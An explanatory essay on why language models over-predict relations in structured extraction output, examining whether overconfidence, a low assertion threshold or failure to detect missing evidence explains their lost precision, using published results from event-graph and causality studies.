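# Why language models assert unsupported relations in structured output, and how far overconfidence explains the loss of precision

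## What an unsupported relation is and how it is counted

Relation extraction turns text into a list of statements about how the things it mentions relate to one another. Each statement is a relation triple of the form (head, relation, tail). For example, a program given a report that a storm made a river flood should produce (storm, caused, flood). Together, the triples form a knowledge graph, in which the heads and tails are nodes and each triple is an edge between two of them. If the nodes are events, it is called an event graph. Search engines, question-answering systems and biomedical databases rely on such graphs because programs can query them far more easily than prose.

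Extracting relations from text used to require a chain of specialised programs to find names, match them to database entries and classify the relations between them. A large language model can do all of this from a written instruction, but it often returns relations that the text doesn't support, so its output agrees poorly with human annotations of the same text. *Cascading Large Language Models for Salient Event Graph Generation* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to overconfidence. Whether that is right depends on what counts as an unsupported relation and on what "overconfident" means, a term researchers use in at least three senses.

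### From text to triples

*Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) compares the two main ways to ask a model for relations, using abstracts of biomedical papers. In pairwise classification, a program marks two entities in the text and asks the model which relation holds between them, and the model may answer "None". The program repeats the question for every other pair, so a text with five entities takes ten calls and a text with twenty takes 190. In joint generation, the model receives all the entities at once and writes every triple in a single reply.

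The joint request can be minimal. A prompt in *GLiDRE* (2025), a paper on a small extraction model, contains a document with numbered entities, a list of permitted relation types, and an instruction to return a list of triples with no explanation. The sample reply printed with it gives the singer Rihanna a citizenship, which is reasonable, but also wrongly lists her concert tour as an "instance of" Rihanna.

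The number of errors depends on the extraction procedure as well as the model. Using the same models and abstracts, Mraz and colleagues found that pairwise classification recovered more true relations than joint generation but also produced more false ones. The false relations often directly linked two entities that the human annotators had connected only through a third. Joint generation kept to the most prominent relations.

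Researchers score either kind of output against a gold annotation, which is the set of relations that human annotators marked in each text. Tan and colleagues had annotators read newspaper articles, pick the events they would put in a summary, and link pairs of those events with one of three relations: one event happened before another, was part of it, or was caused by it, in the sense that it would not have happened without it. Annotators could mark a relation that the article stated or that they could infer from evidence in the article. Mraz and colleagues used a stricter rule, instructing the model in their prompts to ignore anything that required indirect reasoning. A triple that takes one step of inference can therefore be correct under the first rule and incorrect under the second.

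### Three kinds of error

Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, illustrate the problem with a sentence that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace, year of birth and profession, and credits him with the theory of relativity. Their examples of bad triples from that sentence are that Einstein was Swiss, won a Nobel Prize, studied at ETH Zurich and married Mileva Marić. All four are true, but none of them is in the sentence.

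These are imported relations, which are true but absent from the text. A false relation, such as a triple that gives Vienna as Einstein's birthplace, is both untrue and absent from the text. (If the text gave Vienna as his birthplace, the triple would be a correct extraction from a mistaken text.) The term "unsupported relation" covers both imported and false relations, since the text neither states nor implies them.

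Unlike an unsupported relation, an unannotated relation is supported by the text but missing from the gold annotation. Sun (2026) gives the simplest case in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, where annotators record that a is the spouse of b but forget to record that b is the spouse of a. If a model supplies the reverse triple, scoring counts it as an error. The gold label can also be less specific than the text. One abstract in the data of Mraz and colleagues reports that one RNA molecule binds to another, but the gold label for the pair is "Association". A model that answers "Bind" is correct according to the abstract, but scoring counts its answer as wrong.

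The usual word for unsupported output is "hallucination", but its meaning has shifted. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), it meant any content, true or false, that the source document does not support. Paraphrase and legitimate inference did not count. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) even allowed that a true addition from outside the source could improve a summary. Later work on question answering applied the word to claims that are false in the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering would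 not.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026), a reference text R may support a claim c (R ⊨ c), contradict it (R ⊨ ¬c), or do neither. The claim is unsupported in both of the last two cases. Many unsupported claims are not contradicted, so treating lack of support as contradiction inflates the count of falsehoods. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) forbids the judging model to treat a lack of evidence as refutation, because judges tend to do so without that rule.

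Support is the right test for extraction because the task is to record what a given text conveys. A judging prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to individual triples. A triple passes if the text contains or strictly implies it, and fails if only outside knowledge makes it true.

### A worked count

Take an invented news item.

> A storm reached Marden on Monday night and made the river flood. The flood forced the council to close the town's only bridge. The storm also brought down a power line, which left the north of the town without electricity. On Friday the mayor resigned.

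The item has five events: the storm, the flood, the bridge closure, the power cut and the resignation. Suppose annotators looking for causes mark three relations: (storm, caused, flood), (flood, caused, bridge closure) and (storm, caused, power cut). Suppose also that everyone in Marden knows the mayor resigned over the flood, but the item leaves out the reason. A model returns nine relations.

| Relation the model asserts | In the gold | Supported by the text | True in the world |
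|---|---|---|---|
| (storm, caused, flood) | yes | yes | yes |
| (flood, caused, bridge closure) | yes | yes | yes |
| (storm, caused, bridge closure) | no | yes | yes |
| (flood, caused, resignation) | no | no | yes |
| (storm, caused, resignation) | no | no | yes |
| (flood, caused, power cut) | no | no | no |
| (power cut, caused, bridge closure) | no | no | no |
| (bridge closure, caused, resignation) | no | no | no |
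| (power cut, caused, resignation) | no | no | no |

Precision is the share of asserted relations that are in the gold annotation, here 2/9, or 0.22. Recall is the share of gold relations that the model asserts. The model missed the real cause of the power cut, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.33.

Dividing recall by precision cancels out the number of matches and gives the over-prediction ratio, which is the number of asserted relations divided by the number of gold relations. With nine asserted relations and three gold ones, the ratio is 3. It is useful because papers nearly always report precision and recall but often omit the raw counts. It works only when both figures come from the same pooled matches, and it measures how many relations the model asserted, regardless of how many were correct. If the model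 had found all three gold relations and added six wrong ones, the ratio would still have been 3.

All seven misses lower precision equally, although they differ in kind. Four are false, two are imported, and one is unannotated. The unannotated relation, that the storm was a cause of the bridge closure, follows from the first two sentences, but the annotators marked only direct links. If they added it, precision would rise to 0.33, recall to 0.75 and F1 to 0.46, and the over-prediction ratio would fall to 2.25, without any change in the model's output. Counting also cannot show whether an imported relation about the mayor is a lucky guess or knowledge that the model retained from training.

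Some researchers do without a gold annotation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* that a graph with no fixed list of relation types has no single correct version, and had another model, GPT-4.1, grade the triples from 0 to 5. This avoids the problem of unannotated relations but relies on the second model's reading. Reading by hand is slower but safer. In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026), people compared 64 relations extracted with GPT-5 against their source passages. Half came from cases where the graph had failed a check for a particular fact, and even in that half only 4.2% of the judged elements had no basis in the passage. Distortion and over-generalisation were more common, so a failed check doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented something. The sample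 is small and was selected by whether the graph had passed a fact check, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of surplus edges.

### Three meanings of "overconfident"

Confidence is the probability that a model attaches to an assertion being correct, expressed either in words ("I am 80% sure") or through the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. A model is well calibrated if 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. Across its question sets, eleven models had an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine points. This measure can hide errors, because overconfidence on some claims offsets underconfidence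 on others, so researchers also report expected calibration error, which sums the sizes of the gaps at each level of confidence.

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separated three ways psychologists had used the word "overconfidence" in research on people: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself against others, and holding beliefs with too much certainty. People writing about language models also use the word ambiguously, but in different ways.

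**Stated confidence above accuracy** is the strict sense of "overconfidence", and the one used from here on. If the model in the Marden example attached 90% confidence to each of its nine relations, it would be overconfident by 68 points against the gold standard. If it attached 22% to each, it would not be overconfident. Its precision would be 0.22 either way, because precision depends on which relations the model asserts, not on how confident it is.

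**A low bar for asserting** concerns how a model acts on its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of not answering. The models' choices fitted a two-stage account in which a model forms a level of confidence, then answers if it exceeds an implicit threshold. A model with accurate confidence but a very low threshold would make many false assertions.

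Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies yes-or-no judgements, gives a measure of the model's bar for asserting a relation. Let H be the share of real relations that the model asserts and FA the share of unrelated pairs for which it asserts one, and let z convert each rate into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell related pairs from unrelated ones, is d′ = z(H) − z(FA). The criterion, or bar, is c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)), and a negative value means the model leans towards saying yes. The five Marden events form 20 ordered pairs, three of them in the gold, so H is 2/3 and FA is 7/17. That gives a d′ of 0.65 and a c of −0.10, just below neutral. A model with an almost neutral bar can therefore assert three times as many relations as the gold contains, if it discriminates poorly and most pairs are unrelated.

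Accuracy alone does not show a model's criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before saying yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that were almost equally accurate at deciding when to call a software tool, although one rarely called it and the other called it most of the time. In the paper's own test, on whether a given tool would help in a physical situation, 18 of the 21 models with a reliably measured criterion said yes too seldom. That task is quite different from relation extraction, but the result is evidence against the idea that language models generally say yes too readily. The criterion also changes with the wording of the request. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that prompts designed to bias the answers shifted the criterion in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, and shifted sensitivity in only three. The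 paper treats the criterion as a property of the model and prompt together.

The third meaning is **failure to detect missing evidence**. A claim can be true or false even when the available evidence is too thin to settle it, so judging whether the evidence suffices is a separate task (*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, 2026). Earlier work reviewed in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that large models tend to answer even when the supplied text is insufficient.

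This failure can occur even in a model that is not overconfident on ordinary questions. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions. On the unaltered questions, GPT-5 was close to calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.83, while GPT-4o was overconfident, at 0.91 against 0.78. The researchers then replaced the correct option with one stating that the information was insufficient. GPT-5 chose this option 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%, so the better-calibrated model did worse. The test is imperfect because the question itself was unchanged, and a model that knew the missing answer might reasonably have chosen the closest remaining option. GPT-5's confidence also fell to 0.69, so it was sensitive to the change even though it went on answering.

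The three meanings lead to different predictions about extraction, which the following sections test separately. If a model is overconfident, its confidence in its triples should exceed their accuracy. If its bar for asserting a relation is low, that bar should shift when the prompt or output format changes, even if the text does not. If it fails to detect missing evidence, it should still assert a relation after researchers delete the sentence that supports it.

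## The study that named overconfidence as the cause

Tan and colleagues came to their overconfidence explanation while building training data for a small model that turns news articles into event graphs. Such a model needs thousands of examples, and human annotation is expensive. Earlier researchers had produced examples with CAEVO, a program that treats almost every verb as an event, even "say" and "think". Tan and colleagues wanted only the events that matter to a story, so they had a large language model write graphs for 10,231 New York Times articles.

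The model often added relations that the article didn't support. Tan and colleagues write that "these hallucinations stem from the models' overconfidence in their relation predictions". In their account, models infer relations between events without explicit linguistic cues or strong evidence. The models therefore predict far more relations than the gold annotation contains, which lowers precision. The claim appears in the first version of the paper, posted in June 2024, and in the version published in April 2025.

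The researchers' only support for the claim is "preliminary experiments", for which they give no data. They do report other preliminary work in an appendix, where graphs written as Python code scored slightly higher than graphs written in JSON, a common data format. The paper also contains no measurement of confidence. The main results come from Llama3-70B, whose weights are public, so the researchers could have recorded the probability it gave to each "yes", but they report only the answers.

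### From article to graph

Llama3 first writes a one-paragraph summary of the article, on the reasoning that events in the summary are probably important. In response to a second prompt, it lists the events in that summary, each with an actor, a trigger and, if any, an object. For an article about tax cuts in British Columbia, its list included a plan to shrink the civil service by 28% and a freeze on health and education spending.

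The next prompt contains the article, the list of events and the opening lines of a Python program that sets up an empty graph. Llama3 completes the program with one command for each edge and a comment giving the reason for it. The program's existing comments define the relation and forbid cycles, since an event can't happen before itself. In the British Columbia example, Llama3 made the civil-service reduction part of the event "liberals cut spending". Llama3 writes three graphs this way, starting with the hierarchical graph, which records which events are parts of others. It receives that graph when it writes the temporal graph, and both when it writes the causal graph.

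The program then sends the same model a checking prompt, which the paper calls a hallucination grader, once for each edge. The prompt contains the article, the edge written as a sentence, and a question about whether the article supports that sentence. Llama3 outputs "yes" or "no" and then a brief explanation, which comes too late to help it reach the answer. The program deletes every edge that gets a "no".

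Deleting edges lowers recall, so the program puts the remaining edges back into the Python prompt, has Llama3 complete the graph again and grades the new result. It repeats this for up to five rounds, though for most articles Llama3 finds no new edges after two or three.

### Scoring graphs whose events have no fixed wording

Exact matching would fail on these graphs, because a model may write "the river burst its banks" where an annotator wrote "flood". Tan and colleagues therefore devised a score called Hungarian graph similarity, named after a standard algorithm for finding the best overall pairing between two lists. An embedding model first turns each event description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. To compare two edges of the same type, the program measures the similarity of their heads and of their tails and takes the lower value,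 so two edges count as close only if both ends match. The algorithm then pairs predicted edges with gold edges, using each at most once, to maximize the total similarity S.

The precision version of the score is S divided by the number of predicted edges, and the recall version is S divided by the number of gold edges. In the Marden example, the model asserted nine relations and the gold contained three. Two of the nine match exactly and add 1 each to S. The remaining gold edge, (storm, caused, power cut), is paired with the closest remaining prediction, which might be the false edge (flood, caused, power cut). These edges differ only in their heads, so if "storm" and "flood" have a similarity of 0.6, the pair adds 0.6 and S is 2.6. The precision version is then 2.6/9, or 0.29, and the recall version is 2.6/3, or 0.87, compared with 0.22 and 0.67 under exact matching.

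For the overall score, the program pads the shorter list with dummy edges that score zero. In a single article, the overall score equals the lower of the other two scores, here 0.29. The researchers weight each article's overall score by its number of gold edges, so an article with no gold edges of a given type has no effect. This helps explain why some overall scores are higher than the precision scores.

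False edges can get a good deal of credit under this system. In the published example for the embedding model, Salesforce's *SFR-Embedding-Mistral*, matching questions and passages have similarities of 0.87 and 0.82, but a question about baking a cake and a passage on an unrelated subject still have a similarity of 0.37. A recall score of 0.65 therefore doesn't mean that the language model found 65% of the gold relations.

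### What Llama3-70B asserted

The researchers tested the method on 100 human-annotated articles. They compared it with two simpler procedures that prompt Llama3 about every pair of events. One uses a yes-or-no question about whether the article supports a given relation between the two events, and the other uses a question about which relations hold between them. Each cell below gives the scores for hierarchical, temporal and causal relations, in that order.

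| Procedure | Precision | Recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question on every pair | 0.076 / 0.085 / 0.062 | 0.651 / 0.627 / 0.657 | 0.248 / 0.195 / 0.207 |
| "Which relation?" on every pair | 0.288 / 0.135 / 0.185 | 0.375 / 0.604 / 0.513 | 0.268 / 0.261 / 0.256 |
| Python graph | 0.174 / 0.153 / 0.121 | 0.559 / 0.678 / 0.632 | 0.315 / 0.283 / 0.272 |
| Python graph, given the earlier graphs | n/a / 0.211 / 0.135 | n/a / 0.601 / 0.599 | n/a / 0.341 / 0.272 |
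| Full method, with grading and regeneration | 0.196 / 0.294 / 0.198 | 0.544 / 0.509 / 0.529 | 0.334 / 0.327 / 0.295 |
| Small model trained on the full method's graphs | 0.314 / 0.244 / 0.366 | 0.434 / 0.544 / 0.397 | 0.339 / 0.362 / 0.343 |

The precision and recall scores share the numerator S, so dividing recall by precision gives the over-prediction ratio, as it does with ordinary counts. For the yes/no question, the ratio is 8.6 for hierarchical relations, 7.4 for temporal ones and 10.6 for causal ones. The gold annotation contains 245 hierarchical, 310 temporal and 202 causal relations. Multiplying each ratio by the number of gold relations per article gives an estimate of how many edges each procedure asserted per article.

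| Edges per article (estimated, except gold) | Hierarchical | Temporal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold annotation | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Yes/no question on every pair | 21 | 23 | 21 |
| "Which relation?" on every pair | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Python graph | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Python graph, given the earlier graphs | n/a | 9 | 9 |
| Full method | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Small trained model | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Llama3 listed an average of 5.17 events per article, which makes about 22 ordered pairs. When asked about one pair at a time, it seems to have answered yes to nearly everything. It must often have answered yes both to A happening before B and to B happening before A. At most one of those can be true, so about half of its temporal edges were false regardless of the articles' content. These estimates are based on averages, and they would be too high if the scoring program added implied edges to the model's graphs.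 By contrast, Llama3 wrote Python graphs for all 100 articles three times under the full method, and none of them contained a cycle.

The "which relation?" question produced about 23 edges per article across the three types, roughly one for each ordered pair. This would be expected if Llama3 usually named a single relation and rarely answered that there was none.

CAEVO, a statistical classifier that relies on hand-designed features rather than a language model, also over-predicted on this test. Its temporal precision was 0.030 and its recall was 0.558, so it asserted about 19 temporal relations for every gold one, a higher ratio than any of the Llama3 procedures. This was partly because it extracted about 35 events per article, whereas the annotators chose about eight. A relation between two minor events counts against precision even if the article states it outright.

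Some of the lost precision probably also comes from language models choosing events that annotators leave out. The annotators kept only 49% of the events suggested by Mixtral, another language model in the study. An edge needs two events, so if half of a model's events are in the gold annotations, only about a quarter of its edges can match exactly, even if every relation is correct. The similarity score reduces this penalty by giving partial credit, and the paper has no comparable figure for Llama3.

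### Why the grader helps when a similar question fails

Grading and regeneration together raised temporal precision from 0.211 to 0.294, even though the grading question is nearly the same as the one in the yes/no procedure that did so badly. Temporal recall fell from 0.601 to 0.509, and the overall score from 0.341 to 0.327. For causal relations, precision rose from 0.135 to 0.198 and the overall score from 0.272 to 0.295. The hierarchical scores changed less.

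The proportion of true relations among the candidates explains part of this. The annotators' eight or so events form about 60 ordered pairs per article, and 3.1 of those pairs have a temporal relation in the gold, a base rate of about 5%. Among the edges that Llama3 proposes in its Python graph, the share is much higher. Any filter does better on a richer set of candidates, because it multiplies the odds that an edge is correct by a fixed factor:

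odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (pass rate of correct edges / pass rate of incorrect edges)

If the similarity scores are treated as ordinary precision, the rise from 0.211 to 0.294 means that the odds of an edge being correct rise from 0.27 to 0.42. A filter can achieve this by passing correct edges 1.56 times as often as incorrect ones, which is weak discrimination. Applied to all pairs, of which 5% are correct, the same filter would yield a precision of only 0.08, compared with 0.085 for the yes/no procedure.

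Rarity doesn't explain why the grader rejected so many edges, however. If Llama3 says yes to nearly every pair of events, it should also say yes to nearly every edge it has just proposed. Yet the temporal graphs shrank from about nine edges per article to about five. The grader's prompt may be stricter than the yes/no procedure's, which the paper describes as similar but doesn't print. Regeneration may also have dropped some edges. The researchers compared results only with and without the whole loop, so they can't establish that the grader caused the improvement.

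Giving Llama3 the hierarchical graph before it wrote the temporal one also made it more selective, without any checking. Temporal precision rose from 0.153 to 0.211, and the number of temporal edges per article fell from about 14 to nine.

### What human judges accepted

The revised paper adds a human evaluation, in which Tan and colleagues showed new annotators graphs for 50 of the test articles and asked whether each edge was correct. The annotators accepted 60% of the edges from the "which relation?" procedure, 69% from the full method and 70% from the small trained model. For causal relations alone, the gap between the full method and the "which relation?" procedure was wider, at 65% against 48%. The annotators didn't see the output of the yes/no procedure, which over-predicted far more than any of the other Llama3 procedures.

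These acceptance rates are far above the precision scores for the same procedures. The judges accepted 71% of the full method's temporal edges, which had a precision score of 0.294, and 66% of those from the "which relation?" procedure, which had a score of 0.135. The two measures even rank the procedures differently on hierarchical relations, where "which relation?" has the higher precision score (0.288 against 0.196) but the judges accepted more of the full method's edges (71% against 58%). The paper says that the human evaluation agrees with the similarity scores. For these two procedures, it agrees with the overall scores but not with the precision scores, which are closer to what the judges were measuring.

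The full method asserted about 18 relations per article. If 69% of them were correct, each article had about 12 correct relations, but the gold annotations contain fewer than eight. Either the judges were lenient or the gold annotations are incomplete, and they do seem incomplete. If the eight or so events in an average article all happened at different times, about 30 pairs had a true order, and the annotators marked three. An article often leaves the order of two events unclear, so the annotators may have been right to skip many of the other pairs, but it seems unlikely that only one pair in ten had a clear order. Also, 95 of the 100 articles had only one annotator, so nobody else could add what that person had missed.

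The judges may also have been lenient, because a judge only has to find a proposed relation believable, whereas an annotator has to think of it first. The paper doesn't report how often the judges agreed with one another.

It does report how well the three original annotators agreed on the five articles they all worked on. Treating one annotator's relations as the answer key for another's gave an average F1 of 0.677, so even a careful person would fall well short of a perfect score on this task. This figure isn't comparable with the judges' 69%, because F1 also penalises missing relations, while the judges looked only at the relations they were given. Disagreement between annotators doesn't account for precision scores of 0.06 to 0.09.

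### Overconfidence or a low bar

The study gives good evidence that Llama3-70B asserts more relations than annotators mark, and that many of the extra ones are wrong. Its evidence about the cause is much weaker, and some of it counts against overconfidence. On the same articles, Llama3 asserted about 21 hierarchical relations per article when asked yes-or-no questions and about three when asked which relation held. A fixed excess of confidence about how events relate would not produce this sevenfold difference. The wording of the question could produce it by changing either the model's confidence or its threshold for asserting a relation. Only measuring confidence could distinguish these two explanations.

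The paper's description of the grader as removing "low-confident edges" also fits a low bar for asserting relations better than it fits overconfidence. If Llama3 had little confidence in those edges, it wrote them into the graph anyway, which is a different fault from being too sure of them. The paper's more detailed complaint, that models infer relations without cues or strong evidence, is closer to a failure to detect missing evidence. The grader's partial success suggests that Llama3 can sometimes detect missing evidence when asked. But none of the experiments removed the evidence for a relation to see whether the model would still assert it.

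A simpler explanation is that the human annotators and Llama3 received different instructions. The guidelines told the annotators to leave out any relation that logical inference couldn't fully support. The Python prompt for hierarchical relations printed in the paper instructs Llama3 to add relations and explain them, but not to leave out doubtful ones. During training, the annotators also tended to mark too many events as parts of other events, often confusing that relation with causation, and the researchers had to give them further advice.

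The graph scores come from a single 2024 model, and other models and texts can behave quite differently. In *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on pairs for which annotators had found no listed relation, and allowed "no relation" as an answer. GPT-4 gave unsupported relations for less than 0.1% of the pairs from company reports, but about 15% of those from news and web text.

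## How often models over-predict when scored against gold annotation

Tan and colleagues scored one model on 100 articles. Counts for other models come mostly from a narrower task called event causality identification, in which a model answers whether two events in a passage are causally related. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested four OpenAI models on this task. In one test sentence, a woman suspended from her job at a food plant came back with a gun, killed two women and injured a co-worker. The question is whether "suspended" and "injuring" are causally related, and the gold answer is yes.

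The sentences came from two annotated collections of news articles, Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine, and one of Wikipedia articles, MAVEN-ERE. Gao and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2023, using 1,000 pairs from each collection for GPT-4. Each cell below gives, in percent, precision, recall and the share of non-causal pairs that the model accepted as causal.

| Model | Causal-TimeBank | EventStoryLine | MAVEN-ERE |
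|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 5.0 / 75.2 / 58.1 | 23.2 / 80.0 / 56.9 | 19.6 / 92.9 / 78.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 8.5 / 64.4 / 28.1 | 33.2 / 74.4 / 32.3 | 25.0 / 75.1 / 46.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 6.9 / 82.6 / 45.0 | 27.6 / 80.2 / 45.6 | 19.9 / 85.8 / 71.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.1 / 97.4 / 60.9 | 27.2 / 94.7 / 58.6 | 22.5 / 92.4 / 66.1 |

GPT-4 found nearly all the causal pairs, but it asserted 16 times as many as the gold annotation contains on Causal-TimeBank, 3.5 times as many on EventStoryLine and 4.1 times as many on MAVEN-ERE. Far smaller models did better after training on labelled pairs. The best of them, DPJL, had 63.6% precision and 66.7% recall on Causal-TimeBank, and 65.3% precision and 70.8% recall on EventStoryLine.

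### Why precision differs more than fourfold between two collections

GPT-4 accepted almost the same share of the causal pairs in EventStoryLine as in Causal-TimeBank, and almost the same share of the non-causal pairs. Its precision was much higher on EventStoryLine because causal pairs are more common there.

Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-causal pairs that the model accepts. Out of N pairs, πN are causal and the model accepts πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are non-causal, and it accepts (1 − π)FN of those. Dividing the causal pairs accepted by all the pairs accepted gives:

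precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The published percentages for GPT-4 are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts.

| GPT-4, 1,000 pairs from each collection | Causal-TimeBank | EventStoryLine |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pairs in the gold | 39 | 188 |
| Causal pairs accepted | 38 (97.4%) | 178 (94.7%) |
| Non-causal pairs accepted | 585 of 961 (60.9%) | 476 of 812 (58.6%) |
| All pairs accepted | 623 | 654 |
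| Precision | 38/623 = 6.1% | 178/654 = 27.2% |

GPT-4 labeled slightly more than 60% of the pairs in each sample as causal, but causal pairs made up about 4% of the Causal-TimeBank sample and 19% of the EventStoryLine sample. The proportions in the full collections are similar. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, Zhao and Yan (2026) count 298 causal pairs out of 7,656 in Causal-TimeBank (3.9%) and 3,184 out of 17,998 in EventStoryLine (17.7%).

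Expressed in odds, this is the filter formula from the discussion of Tan and colleagues' grader, in which a "yes" multiplies the odds that a pair is causal by R/F. That factor is 1.60 on Causal-TimeBank and 1.62 on EventStoryLine, so a "yes" from GPT-4 was about equally informative on both. If half the pairs in the test set had been causal, GPT-4's precision at its Causal-TimeBank error rates would have been 62%. To reach even 50% precision on Causal-TimeBank itself without losing recall, it would have had to accept at most 4% of the non-causal pairs instead of 61%.

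Precision can be low largely because true relations are rare, so precision scores from collections with different base rates aren't comparable. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate, and accepting 60% of unrelated pairs is a poor result however rare true relations are.

The formula also shows an inconsistency in the figures for trained models. BERT, a small language model from 2018, labelled 46.4% of the causal pairs in Causal-TimeBank as causal, along with 12.2% of the non-causal ones, which implies a precision of about 13%. Gao and colleagues list its precision as 41.4%. They also list its recall as 45.8%, which should match the 46.4% because recall is the same as accuracy on causal pairs. The listed precision and recall probably come from earlier work that used a different selection of pairs. If so, BERT's lead over GPT-4 on this collection is much smaller than the listed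 figures suggest. The EventStoryLine figures are roughly consistent with one another.

On EventStoryLine, GPT-4's sensitivity (d′) works out at 1.40 and BERT's at 1.22, so GPT-4 was at least as good at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones. The models differed in their criterion, which was −0.92 for GPT-4, a strong bias towards answering yes, and +0.37 for BERT. BERT had been trained on thousands of mostly non-causal pairs, whereas GPT-4 was given one pair at a time with no indication that most were unrelated. On MAVEN-ERE, which has far more training data, the models also differed in sensitivity, with BERT at 1.82 and GPT-4 at 1.02.

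A strongly negative criterion is evidence that GPT-4 had a low threshold for asserting relations. It isn't evidence of overconfidence, because the counts record GPT-4's answers but not its confidence in them.

### The explanations Gao and colleagues proposed

Gao and colleagues suspected that the tendency to answer yes starts with reporting bias in the training text, a mismatch between what happens and what people write down. Writers often state that one thing caused another, with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore", but seldom mention that two events are unrelated, so a model trained on such text gets many examples of causal pairs and few of non-causal ones.

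Reporting bias is a plausible explanation, but Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and one of their results doesn't fit it well. They also gave the models pairs of short statements from the e-CARE dataset, with no surrounding text. On these, text-davinci-002 mostly answered no, accepting only 18.5% of the causal pairs and 4.8% of the non-causal ones. Its training text was the same as when it judged the news sentences, so reporting bias can't by itself determine which way a model leans, though it might still contribute to the errors on those sentences.

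Gao and colleagues also suspected preference training, in which developers adjust a model to give answers people rate highly. They say OpenAI made text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002 this way, so comparing the two gives a rough test. On EventStoryLine, the share of non-causal pairs accepted fell from 57% to 32%, while recall fell only from 80% to 74%. The over-prediction ratio dropped from 3.4 to 2.2 on EventStoryLine, from 15 to 7.6 on Causal-TimeBank and from 4.7 to 3.0 on MAVEN-ERE. All three ratios rose again with the next model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had trained further on conversations.

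On the short statements, the share of non-causal pairs accepted rose instead, from 4.8% to 13.6% on e-CARE and from 7.6% to 17.7% on COPA, a similar collection about everyday life. Acceptance of true causes rose by more, from 18.5% to 41.0% on e-CARE and from 55.6% to 80.4% on COPA. By GPT-4, the false-positive rates had reached 42.5% on e-CARE and 61.5% on COPA. This trend led Gao and colleagues to suspect preference training, but most of the increase came after the step that added it. OpenAI disclosed little about how it made these models, so other changes may have affected any of the comparisons.

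Gao and colleagues also ran a more direct test on FLAN-T5-Large, a small open model. Preference training with a public Anthropic dataset raised its false-positive rate on EventStoryLine from 81% to 98.5%. The dataset's preferred replies contain "yes" about twice as often as "no", so training on them could make a model answer "yes" more often without making it more confident about causes. But FLAN-T5-Large already accepted most pairs before this training and is much weaker than the OpenAI models, so the result may not carry over to them.

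The models' written reasoning offers another clue. Gao and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers from each of three models by type of error. Invented conditions, which were either absent from the sentence or false, accounted for 31 of the errors by text-davinci-003, 39 by gpt-3.5-turbo and 45 by GPT-4. In one published example, a man walks into his former office with a shotgun, shoots three people and flees. Asked whether "fleeing" and "walked" are causally related, the model answered yes, reasoning that people flee from intimidating situations and that walking into the office was one. This looks more like inventing a causal link between the two events than finding one in the text. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

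### How examples and wording moved the bar

Adding a few solved examples to the prompt often made over-prediction worse here, although it usually helps a language model with a new task. The table gives results for text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine, with sensitivity and criterion calculated from the published accuracies.

| Prompt | Causal pairs accepted | Non-causal pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
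| Plain question | 74.4% | 32.3% | 1.11 | −0.10 |
| 1 causal and 2 non-causal examples | 92.4% | 64.7% | 1.06 | −0.90 |
| 2 causal and 4 non-causal examples | 98.4% | 81.8% | 1.24 | −1.53 |
| 4 causal and 48 non-causal examples | 71.7% | 23.0% | 1.31 | 0.08 |
| Question worded with "lead to" | 88.3% | 53.5% | 1.10 | −0.64 |
| Question limited to "one-step" causes | 44.4% | 8.3% | 1.24 | 0.76 |

Across the six prompts, the share of non-causal pairs accepted ranged from 8% to 82%, while sensitivity stayed between 1.06 and 1.31. The choice of prompt affected how readily the model accepted pairs far more than how well it distinguished causal from non-causal ones. These results, like Llama3's answers to Tan and colleagues' differently worded questions, fit an acceptance threshold that varies with the prompt better than a fixed excess of confidence.

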